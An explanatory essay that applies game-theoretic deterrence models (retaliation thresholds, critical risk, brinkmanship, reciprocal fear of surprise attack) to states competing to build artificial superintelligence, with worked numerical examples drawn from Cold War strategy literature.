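# Mutual deterrence between AI-armed rivals: why a state might not attack even when it expects to gain

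## The four outcomes and the question of restraint

Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing something by making it fear the consequences. Strategists worked out most of the theory during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built ASI first might gain an advantage that no other state could reverse, so each side has a reason to hurry, to sabotage the other's work, or to attack while it still can. The puzzle is why a state might hold back even when its own analysts expect it to gain by acting.

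The simplest model has two rivals, A and B, each of which can hold back or defect. Defecting here means breaking mutual restraint by racing for ASI, sabotaging the other's AI projects or striking first. There are four possible outcomes. If neither side defects, the status quo continues. If A defects and B fails to respond effectively, A reaches a favourable defection outcome, and B can reach one in the same way. If both defect, the result is conflict.

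Planners can overlook the status quo. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and concluded that building was on balance advantageous. He never mentioned the case in which neither country built, so nothing in his comparison could support restraint.

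### Five games

Each side's best choice depends on how it ranks the four outcomes. Game theorists write R (reward) for each side's payoff when both hold back and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one side defects, it gets T (temptation) and the other gets S (sucker).

In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. A does better by defecting whether B holds back (because T beats R) or defects (because P beats S). B reasons the same way, so both defect and get P, although both would have preferred R. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither side could do better by changing its own move alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to hold. So if the two sides meet only once, A would defect even if it learned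 that B was peaceful.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, swaps the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so that R > T > P > S. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can run off after a rabbit. Every hunter likes the stag best. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and a worse one in which both defect, and each side's best move depends on what it expects of the other. Jervis suggests that a hunter might give up his first choice because he misunderstands the situation, fails to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or suspects that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion gives the others more reason to run off too.

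Chicken has the order T > R > S > P. Each side would like to exploit the other, but conflict is the worst result for both, so a side that is convinced its rival will defect gives way. Jervis notes that the game can shift to chicken if war is bad enough for both sides. A prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken once both rank conflict last. Making war more terrible therefore may not calm a rivalry, because in chicken each side gains by appearing unwilling to ever back down.

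Two more games contain no dilemma to solve. In the harmony game, restraint is best whatever the other side does (R > T and S > P). Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of a convinced free trader, who wants open borders even if every other country closes its own. In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint (P > R), and no bargain can help. Oye observes that conflict would have been inevitable if Washington and Moscow had both preferred an arms race to arms control.

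### Whether the payoff counts retaliation

None of these games is tied to a particular weapon or technology. Nuclear weapons can produce at least two of the games, depending on whether the decision is about building the weapons or firing them.

Suppose an arsenal costs 2 to build, and a state that has the only one can extort concessions worth 5 from its rival. In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone builder ends up with 3 and its rival with −5, while two builders end up with −2 each because their arsenals cancel out.

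*Nuclear deterrence* (2017), a column by the analyst Harrison Schramm published by the operations-research society INFORMS, models two armed sides that each choose to "launch" or "wait", where a side that waits will still retaliate if attacked. If both wait, each gets 0. If both launch, each gets −10. If only one launches, each still gets −10, because the other side's bombers in the air and submarines at sea survive the attack and strike back. The ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack is called a second strike, and in Schramm's game a perfect one leaves neither side with anything to gain by launching.

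Real second strikes are imperfect. Suppose the side that strikes first destroys a fifth of its rival's weapons, which reduces its own loss from 10 to 8. If both launch, each has an even chance of striking first, so its expected payoff is −9. The table compares the two choices using invented numbers, and only their order matters.

| Payoff to A | Building weapons (prisoner's dilemma) | Firing them at a rival able to retaliate (assurance game) |
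|---|---|---|
| Neither defects (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Only A defects (T) | 3 | −8 |
| Only B defects (S) | −5 | −10 |
| Both defect (P) | −2 | −9 |

In the second row, an analyst who forgot about retaliation would score a lone launch as a clean win, perhaps +3, and that one change would turn the right-hand column into a prisoner's dilemma as well. Sometimes that score is correct, because the attack would disarm the victim. Many disagreements about which game two states are playing are therefore disagreements about whether the victim could still retaliate.

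Knowing that a situation is an assurance game also doesn't determine whether a side should wait. If A thinks B equally likely to launch or to wait, waiting is worth −5 on average and launching −8.5, so A should wait. In the encyclopedia's hunting example, the payoffs are 4 for a shared stag, 0 for a deserted hunter and 3 for a hare in any event. At even odds, hunting the stag is worth 2 on average and hunting the hare 3, so the hunter should go for the hare. How much danger a side can tolerate before attacking first becomes better (its critical risk) depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Extreme caution can also wrongly favor attack. A leader who simply avoids the worst possible result will attack in the right-hand column, because the worst result of waiting is −10 and the worst result of launching is −9.

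### Deterrence and assurance

B can keep A from launching in two ways. It can threaten a response that would make launching worse for A than waiting, but the threat must be credible, meaning A believes B would carry it out. B can also ease A's fear by convincing it that no attack is coming, which strategists call assurance. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in treating assurance as part of deterrence, because a threat loses its force if the rival expects punishment whether or not it complies.

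In Jervis's example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev signalled that he was willing to withdraw his missiles and stressed to Kennedy that the Soviet leaders understood they could not attack the United States successfully. The Americans therefore had no reason for a preemptive strike, one meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent. Some American analysts of the time went further and argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, because a side that cannot lose its forces to a surprise attack can wait to see what the other does.

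Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when each side has a secure second strike that could destroy the other. People disagree about which game describes it. In *Deterrence*, a chapter on game theory in American nuclear policy, Amadae (2015) recounts that Schelling began with two superpowers that both wanted peaceful coexistence, which suggests an assurance game. He nevertheless settled on the prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were so high and neither side could be sure of the other's intentions. Amadae thinks this choice did lasting damage. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit even a rival certain to keep the peace, so assurances don't work and each side can only seek a superior threat. In her view, the arsenals of the late 1960s, which could withstand a first strike, and the arms-limitation agreement that followed had removed any trace of a prisoner's dilemma.

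Spelling out the payoffs resolves part of this disagreement. A superpower might want to see the other disarmed without suffering harm itself, which is a prisoner's-dilemma ranking, and still face assurance-game payoffs once it accounts for retaliation from the other's submarines. Amadae's second objection is harder to resolve. Retaliating after deterrence has failed gains a state nothing, so a calculating rival may doubt that the state would do it.

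### Three cases of holding back

A state that refrains from attacking may be in any of three positions.

In the preference case, the state ranks the status quo above even a favourable defection outcome, so it would not attack a rival that could not retaliate. This preference need not be altruistic. Jervis lists ordinary reasons why exploiting another state may be worth little: a military lead may not translate into political gain, conquered land may be poor or expensive to garrison, and victory can upset politics at home. Victory can also frighten other states. Bismarck wanted to preserve the status quo after 1871 but struggled to enlist other powers because they remembered his earlier wars.

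In the threat case, the state would most like to attack without facing retaliation, but retaliation is likely enough to make attacking worse than the status quo. Suppose an unanswered attack is worth 3, an answered one −8 and the status quo 0. If the chance of retaliation is one half, attacking is worth −2.5 on average, so the state does not attack. The same is true whenever the probability of retaliation is above a certain level, called the retaliation threshold.

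The estimate case uses the same payoffs but a different forecast. The state's analysts put the chance of retaliation at only 20%, which makes attacking worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = +0.8. Attacking is now the better choice by the state's best estimate, but the state still holds back.

The three cases look identical from outside because no attack occurs in any of them. Schramm describes the data on deterrence as censored, because only its failures show up. Oye relays related advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, who suggested checking for harmony when we see cooperation before asking how anyone resisted temptation. A long peace between two states is therefore weak evidence that threats kept it. The difference between the cases matters a great deal for policy. If B's power to retaliate decays, a rival in the threat case may take advantage, while a rival in the preference case will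 not. Restraint in the estimate case depends on something outside the forecast that needs explaining.

The estimate case seems contradictory at first. On the standard view, as the encyclopedia puts it, a rational self-interested player should prefer a higher expected payoff to a lower one. If the payoffs are utilities, they already include everything the decision-maker cares about, including lives, conscience, domestic politics and dislike of risk. A rational leader would then prefer the status quo only if it had the higher expected utility, and so could not turn down +0.8 for 0.

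So the "estimated gains" must be something narrower. They might be material gains, such as territory or market share, which leave out part of what the leader values. If the leader weighs the loss from retaliation twice as heavily as the analysts did, the same 20% risk gives 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8, and waiting is the better choice. Or the estimate might be an unadjusted forecast. A leader who has seen confident staff papers before may read 20% as 30%, which lowers the expected value of attacking to −0.3. The leader may also not be maximising anything, but following a rule or losing his nerve. Jervis thought statesmen commonly hesitate in this way, even when everything they see points to a quick victory, because most of them know that war sets off events they cannot control. He did not measure how common this is, but he could point to Japan in 1895, which won its war and then lost its gains in the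 diplomacy that followed.

### Racing, sabotage and first strikes

So far, "defection" has covered three acts that all break restraint but otherwise have little in common. Racing means building ASI as fast as possible. Sabotage means damaging the rival's AI work, for instance by corrupting its software or cutting power to its data centres. A first strike is a military attack, possibly nuclear, and may be either preemptive or preventive, where preventive means aimed at stopping a rival from growing stronger later. A finding about one of these acts may not hold for another, mainly because their payoffs differ.

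The case against a nuclear first strike rests on the victim's ability to hit back. A state in an AI race can meet disaster without any retaliation if it loses control of what it has built, and if that is likely enough, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But a state that wins the race and keeps control might be able to disarm its rival, removing the threat of a second strike that discourages a nuclear launch. The two cases also differ in timing. Jervis argues that cooperation is easier when states can break one large transaction into many small ones and check at each step whether the other has kept its word. Unlike a surprise attack, a race that lasts months or years gives them some chances to do this.

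Lonergan separates deterring the development of an AI capability from deterring its use, and thinks development is much harder to deter. A state cannot easily set a red line for a system that does not exist yet, or say which signs would show that a rival was about to cross it. If everyone believes the prize is enormous, no threat may be big enough to deter them. The builders may also be private firms with their own interests. She allows that a credible threat to data centres, energy supplies or access to chips might change a rival's calculation. She reasons mostly from existing technology and by analogy with cyberspace, so her arguments are grounds for caution more than findings.

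Sabotage breaks restraint, but it can also serve as punishment for a rival's racing, as it does in the proposed regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that prepares to sabotage may see itself as enforcing the status quo, while its target sees preparations for an attack. Lonergan cites evidence that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber operations in general but have done better with specific attacks in specific contexts. Success in deterring first strikes could even make sabotage more tempting, because two states that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to hurt each other in smaller ways. Deterrence theorists call this the stability-instability paradox.

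## Theory: credible retaliation and the fear of being attacked first

Most Cold War deterrence theorists focused on one kind of defection, the first strike, and asked when a calculating government would decide against it. Their answers depend mainly on two probabilities. For a government to hold back, the chance that its rival would retaliate must be high enough to make attacking a bad bet, and the chance that the rival is about to attack anyway must be low enough to make waiting worth the risk. A state that fully expects retaliation may still attack if it fears being attacked first.

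### How likely retaliation has to be

Suppose a state values the status quo at Q, an attack that goes unanswered at V, and a war in which the victim retaliates at K. If it puts the chance of retaliation at r, attacking is worth (1 − r)V + rK on average. Holding back is at least as good when

r ≥ (V − Q) / (V − K).

The right-hand side is the retaliation threshold. Its numerator is how much more the state would gain from attacking without retaliation than from waiting, and its denominator is the difference between the best and worst results of attacking. With Q = 60, V = 100 and K = 0, the threshold is 40%. Waiting is worth 60, so the state attacks if the chance of retaliation is 30%, which makes attacking worth 70, but waits if the chance is 50%, which makes attacking worth 50.

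Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), derives the same condition in simpler units. He sets the status quo at 0, a successful attack at 1 and war at −X, which makes the threshold 1/(1 + X). In the example above, a successful attack gains 40 and war loses 60, so X is 1.5 and the threshold is again 40%.

Lowering V to 50 gives the preference case, in which even an unanswered attack is worth less than the status quo. The formula gives −20%, which means that no threat is needed. A low V would explain why the United States has not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* repeats a jibe by Jervis that theorists who explain peace by the balance of power cannot explain this.

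At the other extreme, war may hurt the attacker too little to deter an attack. If K is 70, the formula requires a 133% chance of retaliation, so even certain retaliation would not be enough. Zagare calls a threat "capable" only if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than the status quo, and even a fully believable threat can fail this test.

A state can make its rival easier to deter in more than one way. Lowering K from 0 to −100 halves the threshold to 20%, and so does raising Q from 60 to 80. A state that gives its rival more to lose from upsetting the peace can therefore deter it with a less certain threat. Making the peace miserable for the rival means the threat must be more certain, since the threshold rises to 70% if Q falls to 30.

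### Why a rival may doubt the threat

Suppose that, once attacked, the victim ends up with 20 if it does not retaliate and −50 if it retaliates and brings on a full exchange. A calculating attacker works backwards from that choice, a method called backward induction. It concludes that the victim will accept the loss, so it puts r near zero and attacks, even if the victim has promised retaliation for years. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, because the threatener would rather not carry it out once attacked.

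Many Cold War strategists modeled the nuclear rivalry as a game of chicken, in which conflict is the worst result for both sides. But the status quo is not an equilibrium in chicken, since either side would gain by defecting while the other held back. Zagare argues that these strategists could explain the long peace only by treating leaders as rational when a threat deterred them and irrational when they made one. In *Credibility and deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2009) make the same objection to any threat that assumes a state can commit itself to acting irrationally.

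One way for a state to make its threat of retaliation credible is to give up the choice of whether to retaliate. Schelling describes the American troops in Europe as a "trip wire", there to convince the Soviet Union that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether or not it wanted to be involved. A machine that retaliated without consulting anyone would remove the choice more completely. But if a complete commitment fails to deter, because the threatener misjudged its rival or the rival didn't understand the message, both suffer the disaster that the threat was supposed to prevent.

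### Risks that nobody fully controls

Schelling's own solution was to threaten a chance of disaster. A government that would never choose mutual destruction might still be willing to run a small risk of it.

His arithmetic shows why the best threat carries the lowest chance of retaliation that still deters the rival. Suppose the threatener gets 1 if the rival complies, 0 if the rival attacks and gets away with it, and −5 if the threatener has to retaliate. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the threat will fail however likely retaliation is, because the rival has misunderstood it or is beyond deterring. A threat of certain retaliation is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the threatener does better by making no threat at all. If any chance of retaliation above 40% would otherwise deter the rival, a threat of just over 40% works equally well in the other 80% of cases and is worth about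 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = +0.4.

Schelling's second reason for moderation is that a threat is sometimes carried out even when the other side has complied. A state quick enough to retaliate against every violation will probably also retaliate against some rivals that complied.

Schelling argues that a state can't threaten a 40% chance of retaliation just by announcing that it *may* retaliate. The state would be admitting that it still has a choice, and its rival can guess what it will choose. The uncertainty has to come from something outside the state's control, and he thought crises supplied plenty of it. Forces go on alert and false alarms become more dangerous. Decisions depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies are finished. Officers act on delegated authority, and each side misreads what the other has committed itself to. A limited war is frightening partly because of the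 casualties and partly because neither government can be sure of keeping it limited.

Schelling therefore described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom, with the two rivals roped together, rather than as a cliff edge where one stands firmly and decides whether to jump. Moving down the slope is credible because no one has to choose to fall. He thought that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky and because the Communist side could raise or lower the risk by its response.

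A threat of this kind can remain credible even after a rival defies it and no war follows. The rival has learned little, much as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe. But the risk must be real, and a state that runs a 5% risk of catastrophe in each of ten crises has about a 40% chance of suffering at least one.

Schelling also distinguishes between deterring a rival, which means keeping it from starting something, and compelling it, which means making it stop. A state may deter a rival just by standing in the way and leaving the next move to the rival. To compel, it usually has to start the punishment, or the risk, and keep it going until the rival complies. Demanding that a rival abandon an ASI project that is already running is an attempt to compel.

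The political scientist Robert Powell built a series of formal models of brinkmanship. In them, each side can give in or raise the shared risk of disaster a little. A side's resolve is the greatest risk of disaster it would run to avoid giving in. Suppose a state values winning at 100, giving in at 50 and disaster at −100. Running a risk x of disaster to win is worth 100 − 200x, which is better than giving in as long as x is below 25%. If both sides knew each other's resolve, the less resolute would concede immediately and there would be no crisis. Because each knows only its own resolve, both have a reason to raise the risk a little further in case the other gives in, and sometimes disaster happens before either does.

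This answers the complaint about irrational threats, because nobody in the model ever chooses mutual destruction, and each escalation can be worth its risk to the side that makes it. The early brinkmanship models could explain little about military strength, which they left out largely by assumption. Powell later added a trade-off in which using more force improves a state's chances in the fighting but also raises the risk of catastrophe. In that version, a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side. When extra force adds more risk, intense fighting becomes less likely and lower-level fighting more likely, which is the stability-instability paradox, derived here from the players' calculations.

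### Rivals whose preferences are unknown

In their 1991 article *Credibility, Uncertainty, and Deterrence* and their 2000 book *Perfect Deterrence*, Kilgour and Zagare dropped the assumption that every state ranks conflict last. Some states would rather fight than concede, so retaliating is the better choice for them once they are attacked. A potential attacker may not know which kind of state it faces.

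Each side in the game is either hard, meaning it prefers conflict to conceding, or soft, meaning it prefers to concede. Each knows its own type but can only assign a probability to the other being hard. That probability is the other side's credibility, and it serves as r in the threshold. With Q = 60, V = 100 and K = 0, a state holds back if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival is hard. A hard state is more difficult to deter because it minds war less. If its K is 20, its threshold is 40/80, or 50%.

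*Uncertainty and mutual deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2009), a chapter of the 2000 book, sets out the credibility principle that "perfect deterrence requires perfect credibility" if the players are rational, know each other's preferences and cannot make binding agreements. Uncertainty relaxes this requirement. A soft state can benefit from its rival's suspicion that it might be hard, without ever having to prove that it is.

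When only one side wants change, deterrence can depend on the challenger's willingness to fight as well as the defender's. Zagare describes a game in which a challenger either leaves the status quo alone or makes a demand. The defender then concedes or resists, and a challenger that meets resistance backs down or fights. Suppose both rank a fight last. The defender would resist a demand because the challenger would then back down. The challenger prefers the status quo to a public defeat, so it never makes the demand, and deterrence works although neither side would fight. If the challenger would instead rather fight than back down, the defender concedes and deterrence fails, even though the defender's threat is no less credible than before.

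Zagare faults earlier theorists for ignoring how satisfied each side is with the status quo. In his terms, a defender prefers the status quo to any alternative, while a challenger would overturn it if the losses were small enough. A relationship with one challenger is easier to stabilise than one with two. Satisfaction also affects whether a threat is capable, because the threatened war has to be worse for the rival than the status quo.

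This leads Zagare to disagree with the view that the more destructive war would be, the safer everyone is. The expected damage from war must exceed a certain minimum before any threat can deter, but above a higher level, more damage does not make deterrence more likely to succeed. It can weaken deterrence when the aim is to protect an ally, because a state becomes less likely to fight on another's behalf as the expected damage rises. Zagare therefore favours arsenals just big enough to deter, and cooperating if the rival does. He cites statistical support for his theory over its competitors, though he helped build it.

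In each of his theory's games with uncertain preferences, there is an equilibrium in which nobody contests the status quo, but there are usually others, some of which can end in complete breakdown. This is the least reassuring part of the theory, because the same preferences and the same beliefs about who is hard can lead to either peace or war, depending on what leaders choose.

### How much fear a state can bear

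The rival is a possible victim, but it may also be planning its own attack. If it is, a state that waits risks being attacked first.

Let p be the chance that the rival attacks. Write A for the value of attacking a rival that waits, B for the value when both attack, and L for the value of waiting and suffering the first blow. (A and B are payoffs here, no longer the names of the two states.) Waiting is worth (1 − p)Q + pL. Attacking is worth (1 − p)A + pB. Attacking is the better choice when p(B − L) is larger than (1 − p)(Q − A), which rearranges to

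p > (Q − A) / [(Q − A) + (B − L)].

The right-hand side is the critical risk. Schelling gives an equivalent formula in a footnote, where he describes Q − A as the loss from attacking by mistake and B − L as the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. With Q = 60, A = 30, B = 0 and L = −10, the critical risk is 30/40, or 75%, so the state can be fairly sure that an attack is coming and still do better by waiting. If the first blow would be much more damaging, so that L = −60, the critical risk drops to 30/90, or 33%. The state still gains nothing by attacking a peaceful rival, but it has far more to fear from being attacked first.

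The name comes from Ellsberg's RAND Corporation paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His formula, (Q − A)/(Q − L), is slightly different because he assumes that a state that strikes gets the same result whatever its rival was planning, which amounts to setting B equal to A. It gives 43% and 25% for the two cases. The exact figures depend on what happens when both states attack at once, but in both versions a more vulnerable state is quicker to attack.

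The two thresholds are linked through A, the expected value of attacking a waiting rival. The attack is worth V if the rival does not retaliate and K if it does, so for given V and K, the chance of retaliation determines A. With V = 100 and K = 0, a 70% chance of retaliation makes A equal to 30, the figure used above. The table keeps Q = 60 and B = 0 and varies the other values.

| Chance of retaliation | Value of attacking a waiting rival (A) | Critical risk if L = −10 | Critical risk if L = −60 |
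|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 14% |
| 70% | 30 | 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 86% | 50% |

When the chance of retaliation is at the 40% threshold, the state is only just deterred, and any fear of being attacked first will make it attack. Raising the chance of retaliation further strengthens deterrence a great deal at first and then less. Even when retaliation is certain, a state that would suffer badly from a first blow will attack if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack. Protecting the state's own forces can remove this motive, which threats of retaliation cannot do.

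Ellsberg used this to criticise the common practice in military planning of judging every new weapon by whether it made a Soviet attack less rewarding. His example was a proposal to put medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have reduced what Moscow could gain from striking first, but only slightly, because Soviet missiles and bombers could have destroyed them on the ground. They would also have made an American first strike much more damaging. In the terms above, suppose A falls from 30 to 25 and L from −10 to −60. By the usual test deterrence has improved, but the Soviet critical risk has fallen from 75% to 37%, and Moscow has new reason to think an American attack likely. American leaders would also have a lower critical risk, because they would have more to gain from going first. Submarines, hardened silos and bombers kept in the air avoid most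 of this problem, because they survive an attack without adding much to what a first strike could do.

Ellsberg also recommended keeping a wide margin between the value of waiting and the value of striking, because American estimates of Soviet payoffs might be wrong, the payoffs might change, or a subordinate might act without orders. A rival that sees striking as much worse than waiting also has more reason to guard against accidents. The margin can shrink without any new weapon. The causes he lists include setbacks at home, lost allies and political defeats, which all make peace look less attractive. A state that expected to fall steadily behind in AI would be in a similar position. If its Q fell from 60 to 40, its critical risk would drop from 75% to 50%, or from 33% to 14% if it were vulnerable.

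### When each side fears the other's fear

Ellsberg treated the chance of a rival's attack as given. But the rival is making the same calculation, so its chance of attacking depends partly on what it expects. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such expectations could lead two rational players into war. He later included the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where it begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

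In Schelling's first model, the danger of war either stays at its initial level or becomes a certainty, rather than growing gradually as each side's fear feeds the other's. The model values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5, so a side does better to attack if it thinks the risk of being attacked is above 50%. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or error, and both sides know both chances. If each chance is 20%, both sides still choose to wait, and the expected value of the game to each falls from 1 to 0.64. If each is 80%, both attack deliberately. They also both attack if one side's chance is 80% and the other's is 20%, because the safer side attacks in self-defence and the other expects it to. Worries about what the other side thinks one thinks don't increase the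 danger, because each side can work out what both will do from the two known chances.

Schelling could produce a spiral of mutual fear by assuming that fear makes each side more likely to shoot, as it would a nervous householder. He then found a version in which both sides act rationally. A warning system can miss an attack, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber. With a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that becomes more worried about a surprise attack will rationally set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Its rival sees the greater danger and adjusts its own system in the same way.

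A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the fear of being attacked first can raise the chance of an attack. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is a basic 2% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20%. If each adds all of it, there is no level at which they settle.

Both states would be safer if they agreed to require stronger evidence of an attack before striking. But Schelling points out that neither can inspect the other's rule for interpreting ambiguous evidence. He suggests working on things that a rival can see. A state might make its own forces visibly less capable of a surprise attack, or pay to improve its rival's warning system if the rival can't afford to. However, some technical improvements could lead states to act on weaker evidence, producing more false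 alarms.

Schelling's first model is reassuring because it assumes that nothing important is hidden. Half a century later, *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel 2008, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) dropped that assumption and reached a much bleaker result. In its model, two armed groups choose in each period between peace and attack, and the game continues until somebody attacks. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as neither gains by attacking a peaceful rival. In the notation above, the condition is Q ≥ A, where Q now includes all the future benefits of peace. How badly the victim of a surprise attack would fare doesn't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects to be attacked.

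Now suppose that each side has its own reading of how much peace is worth, and that the readings are very accurate but not quite identical. Each side will attack if its reading falls below some cutoff. Consider a side whose reading lands exactly on the cutoff. Its rival's reading is about as likely to be slightly lower as slightly higher, so this side faces roughly an even chance of attack. Better instruments don't help, since they bring the two readings closer together without telling either side which is the higher. Peace therefore has to be the better choice at even odds. When the two sides are alike, this requires

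Q + L > A + B,

which is the same as a critical risk above 50%.

With Q = 60, A = 30 and B = 0, both earlier cases pass the full-information test, because 60 is greater than 30. Under slight uncertainty, peace survives if L = −10 but collapses if L = −60, because Q would then have to exceed 90. In the second case, immediate war is the only outcome left as the errors shrink towards zero, so a state could pass every test of the retaliation threshold and still end up at war. Neither side wants to attack a peaceful rival, and both know this almost exactly, but each attacks because it can't rely on the other's reading of the situation.

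The argument requires some possibility, however remote, of a reading so bad that a side would attack whatever it expected its rival to do. The fear of being attacked starts with such readings and spreads to progressively better ones. A side that expects an attack must also do better by attacking than by waiting. If B were no higher than L, fear would not justify going first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also deliberately left out bargaining and transfers between the two groups. A hotline or a summit might help by giving both sides the same reading, but the model does not include either.

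### What more weapons do

With full information, adding weapons to both sides always makes peace easier to keep in this model, because the only effect that matters is that a surprise attack does more harm to the attacker.

With slight uncertainty, more weapons can make peace either more or less secure. They make attacking less attractive (A falls), but they may increase the harm from suffering a surprise attack by more (L falls faster). In that case, they increase fear even as they reduce greed. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that peace is most secure when arsenals become extremely large, provided that the advantage of going first then shrinks to its lowest level. If both sides lose everything regardless of who attacks first, neither gains by hurrying. Intermediate arsenals can be more dangerous than small or very large ones. The numbers below are invented to fit these assumptions, with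 Q = 60 throughout.

| Arsenal on each side | Surprise attack (A) | Both attack (B) | Caught waiting (L) | Critical risk | Peace with full information | Peace with slight uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 40 | 35 | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 30 | 0 | −60 | 33% | Yes | No |
| Enormous | −90 | −95 | −99 | 97% | Yes | Yes |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this as a way to reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped prevent the Cold War from becoming open war and that semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They do not test either belief. Their result depends on how damage grows as arsenals do, so it gives no general rule about whether a new weapon would deter war or encourage it.

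Inequality can also either harm or help peace. With full information it always harms peace, because the stronger side becomes more tempted to attack. With slight uncertainty it can prevent a war that equal sides might fight. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side gains almost nothing by going first, so both have less reason to preempt. This holds only while the weaker side keeps enough force to make conquest unattractive. Zagare also thinks that unequal relationships can be very stable, for the different reason that they more often contain a single challenger. Neither argument gives the weaker side reason to feel safe if the stronger side is about to acquire the means to disarm it completely.

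### What theory leaves open

The models give exact thresholds for payoffs that nobody can measure. A government that puts the chance of retaliation between 30% and 50% learns very little from a threshold of 40%. It also can't use the algebra to determine whether AI would make submarines easier to find, which would lower r, or make its own command system more fragile, which would lower L. A single technology could do both, and the two dangers require different remedies.

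Past disputes might in principle help estimate the numbers in these models, but the relationships are hard to infer from the data. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found that many of the variables in the deterrence calculation do not consistently raise or lower the chance of success or war. Zagare (2023) notes that his own theory and its older rivals focused on pairs of states, but that a defender of today's international order faces two dissatisfied nuclear powers, and that its best policy depends partly on relations between those two. None of these models includes the firms that build AI as players.

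These models also exclude the estimate case, because a state in them always takes the larger expected payoff. Schelling came close to it in a footnote to the story of the burglar. His model allowed for a man who shoots when he shouldn't, and the footnote considers one who fails to shoot when he should, perhaps because he forgot to load his gun. Schelling thought that if the other man knew of this possibility, both would probably be less likely to shoot, but he did not build it into the model.

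## Theory: why an estimate that favours attack may not justify one

Suppose again that the status quo is worth 60, an unanswered attack 100 and a war with retaliation 0, so that the retaliation threshold is 40%. If a state's analysts put the chance of retaliation at 25%, attacking is worth 75 on average, compared with 60 for the status quo. In the estimate case, the state still doesn't attack.

Some explanations for why a state might not attack despite an expected gain give reasons to lower the estimate of that gain, while others give reasons not to decide by the average outcome even if the estimate is right. All of them are weaker if peace is likely to get worse. Defection here means attacking, by a first strike or by sabotage. The figures cover only material results such as territory, wealth and influence, though leaders care about other things too.

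### Dislike of risk

A risk-averse leader prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same average. Economists represent this with a utility function in which each extra unit adds less than the one before, such as the square root. The status quo then has a utility of √60, or about 7.75. The attack has a utility of 0.75 × √100 + 0.25 × √0 = 7.5, so the leader does not attack. For this leader, the retaliation threshold is about 23% instead of 40%.

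The margin is thin. If utility were the outcome raised to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5, the attack would win.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks it plausible that leaders dislike gambling on war, since they normally want to keep their territory and power. He compares a leader who enjoys such gambles to a compulsive gambler, who would sooner or later lose the state, and suggests Hitler as a possible exception to the usual dislike. He also concludes that a military technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, can make war less attractive to states that care mainly about survival.

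Attitudes to risk seem to differ between kinds of state. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, found that democracies tended to be risk-averse whatever their strategic situation, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than stable states.

O'Neill objects in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that this use of the concept is often meaningless. A curved utility function makes sense only if the outcomes can be measured on a scale with equal intervals, as money can, and the outcomes of international decisions usually can't. Nobody can measure whether the step from defeat to peace is one and a half times the step from peace to dominance, as the figures 0, 60 and 100 imply. If someone assigned the same peace a value of 50 instead, its square root would be 7.07 and the calculation would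 favour attacking.

This objection does not apply to one part of the example, the claim that the leader would give up peace only for a better than 77% chance of dominance, because that claim does not depend on a scale. But it does not explain why the leader has this preference.

### Plans that look better than they are

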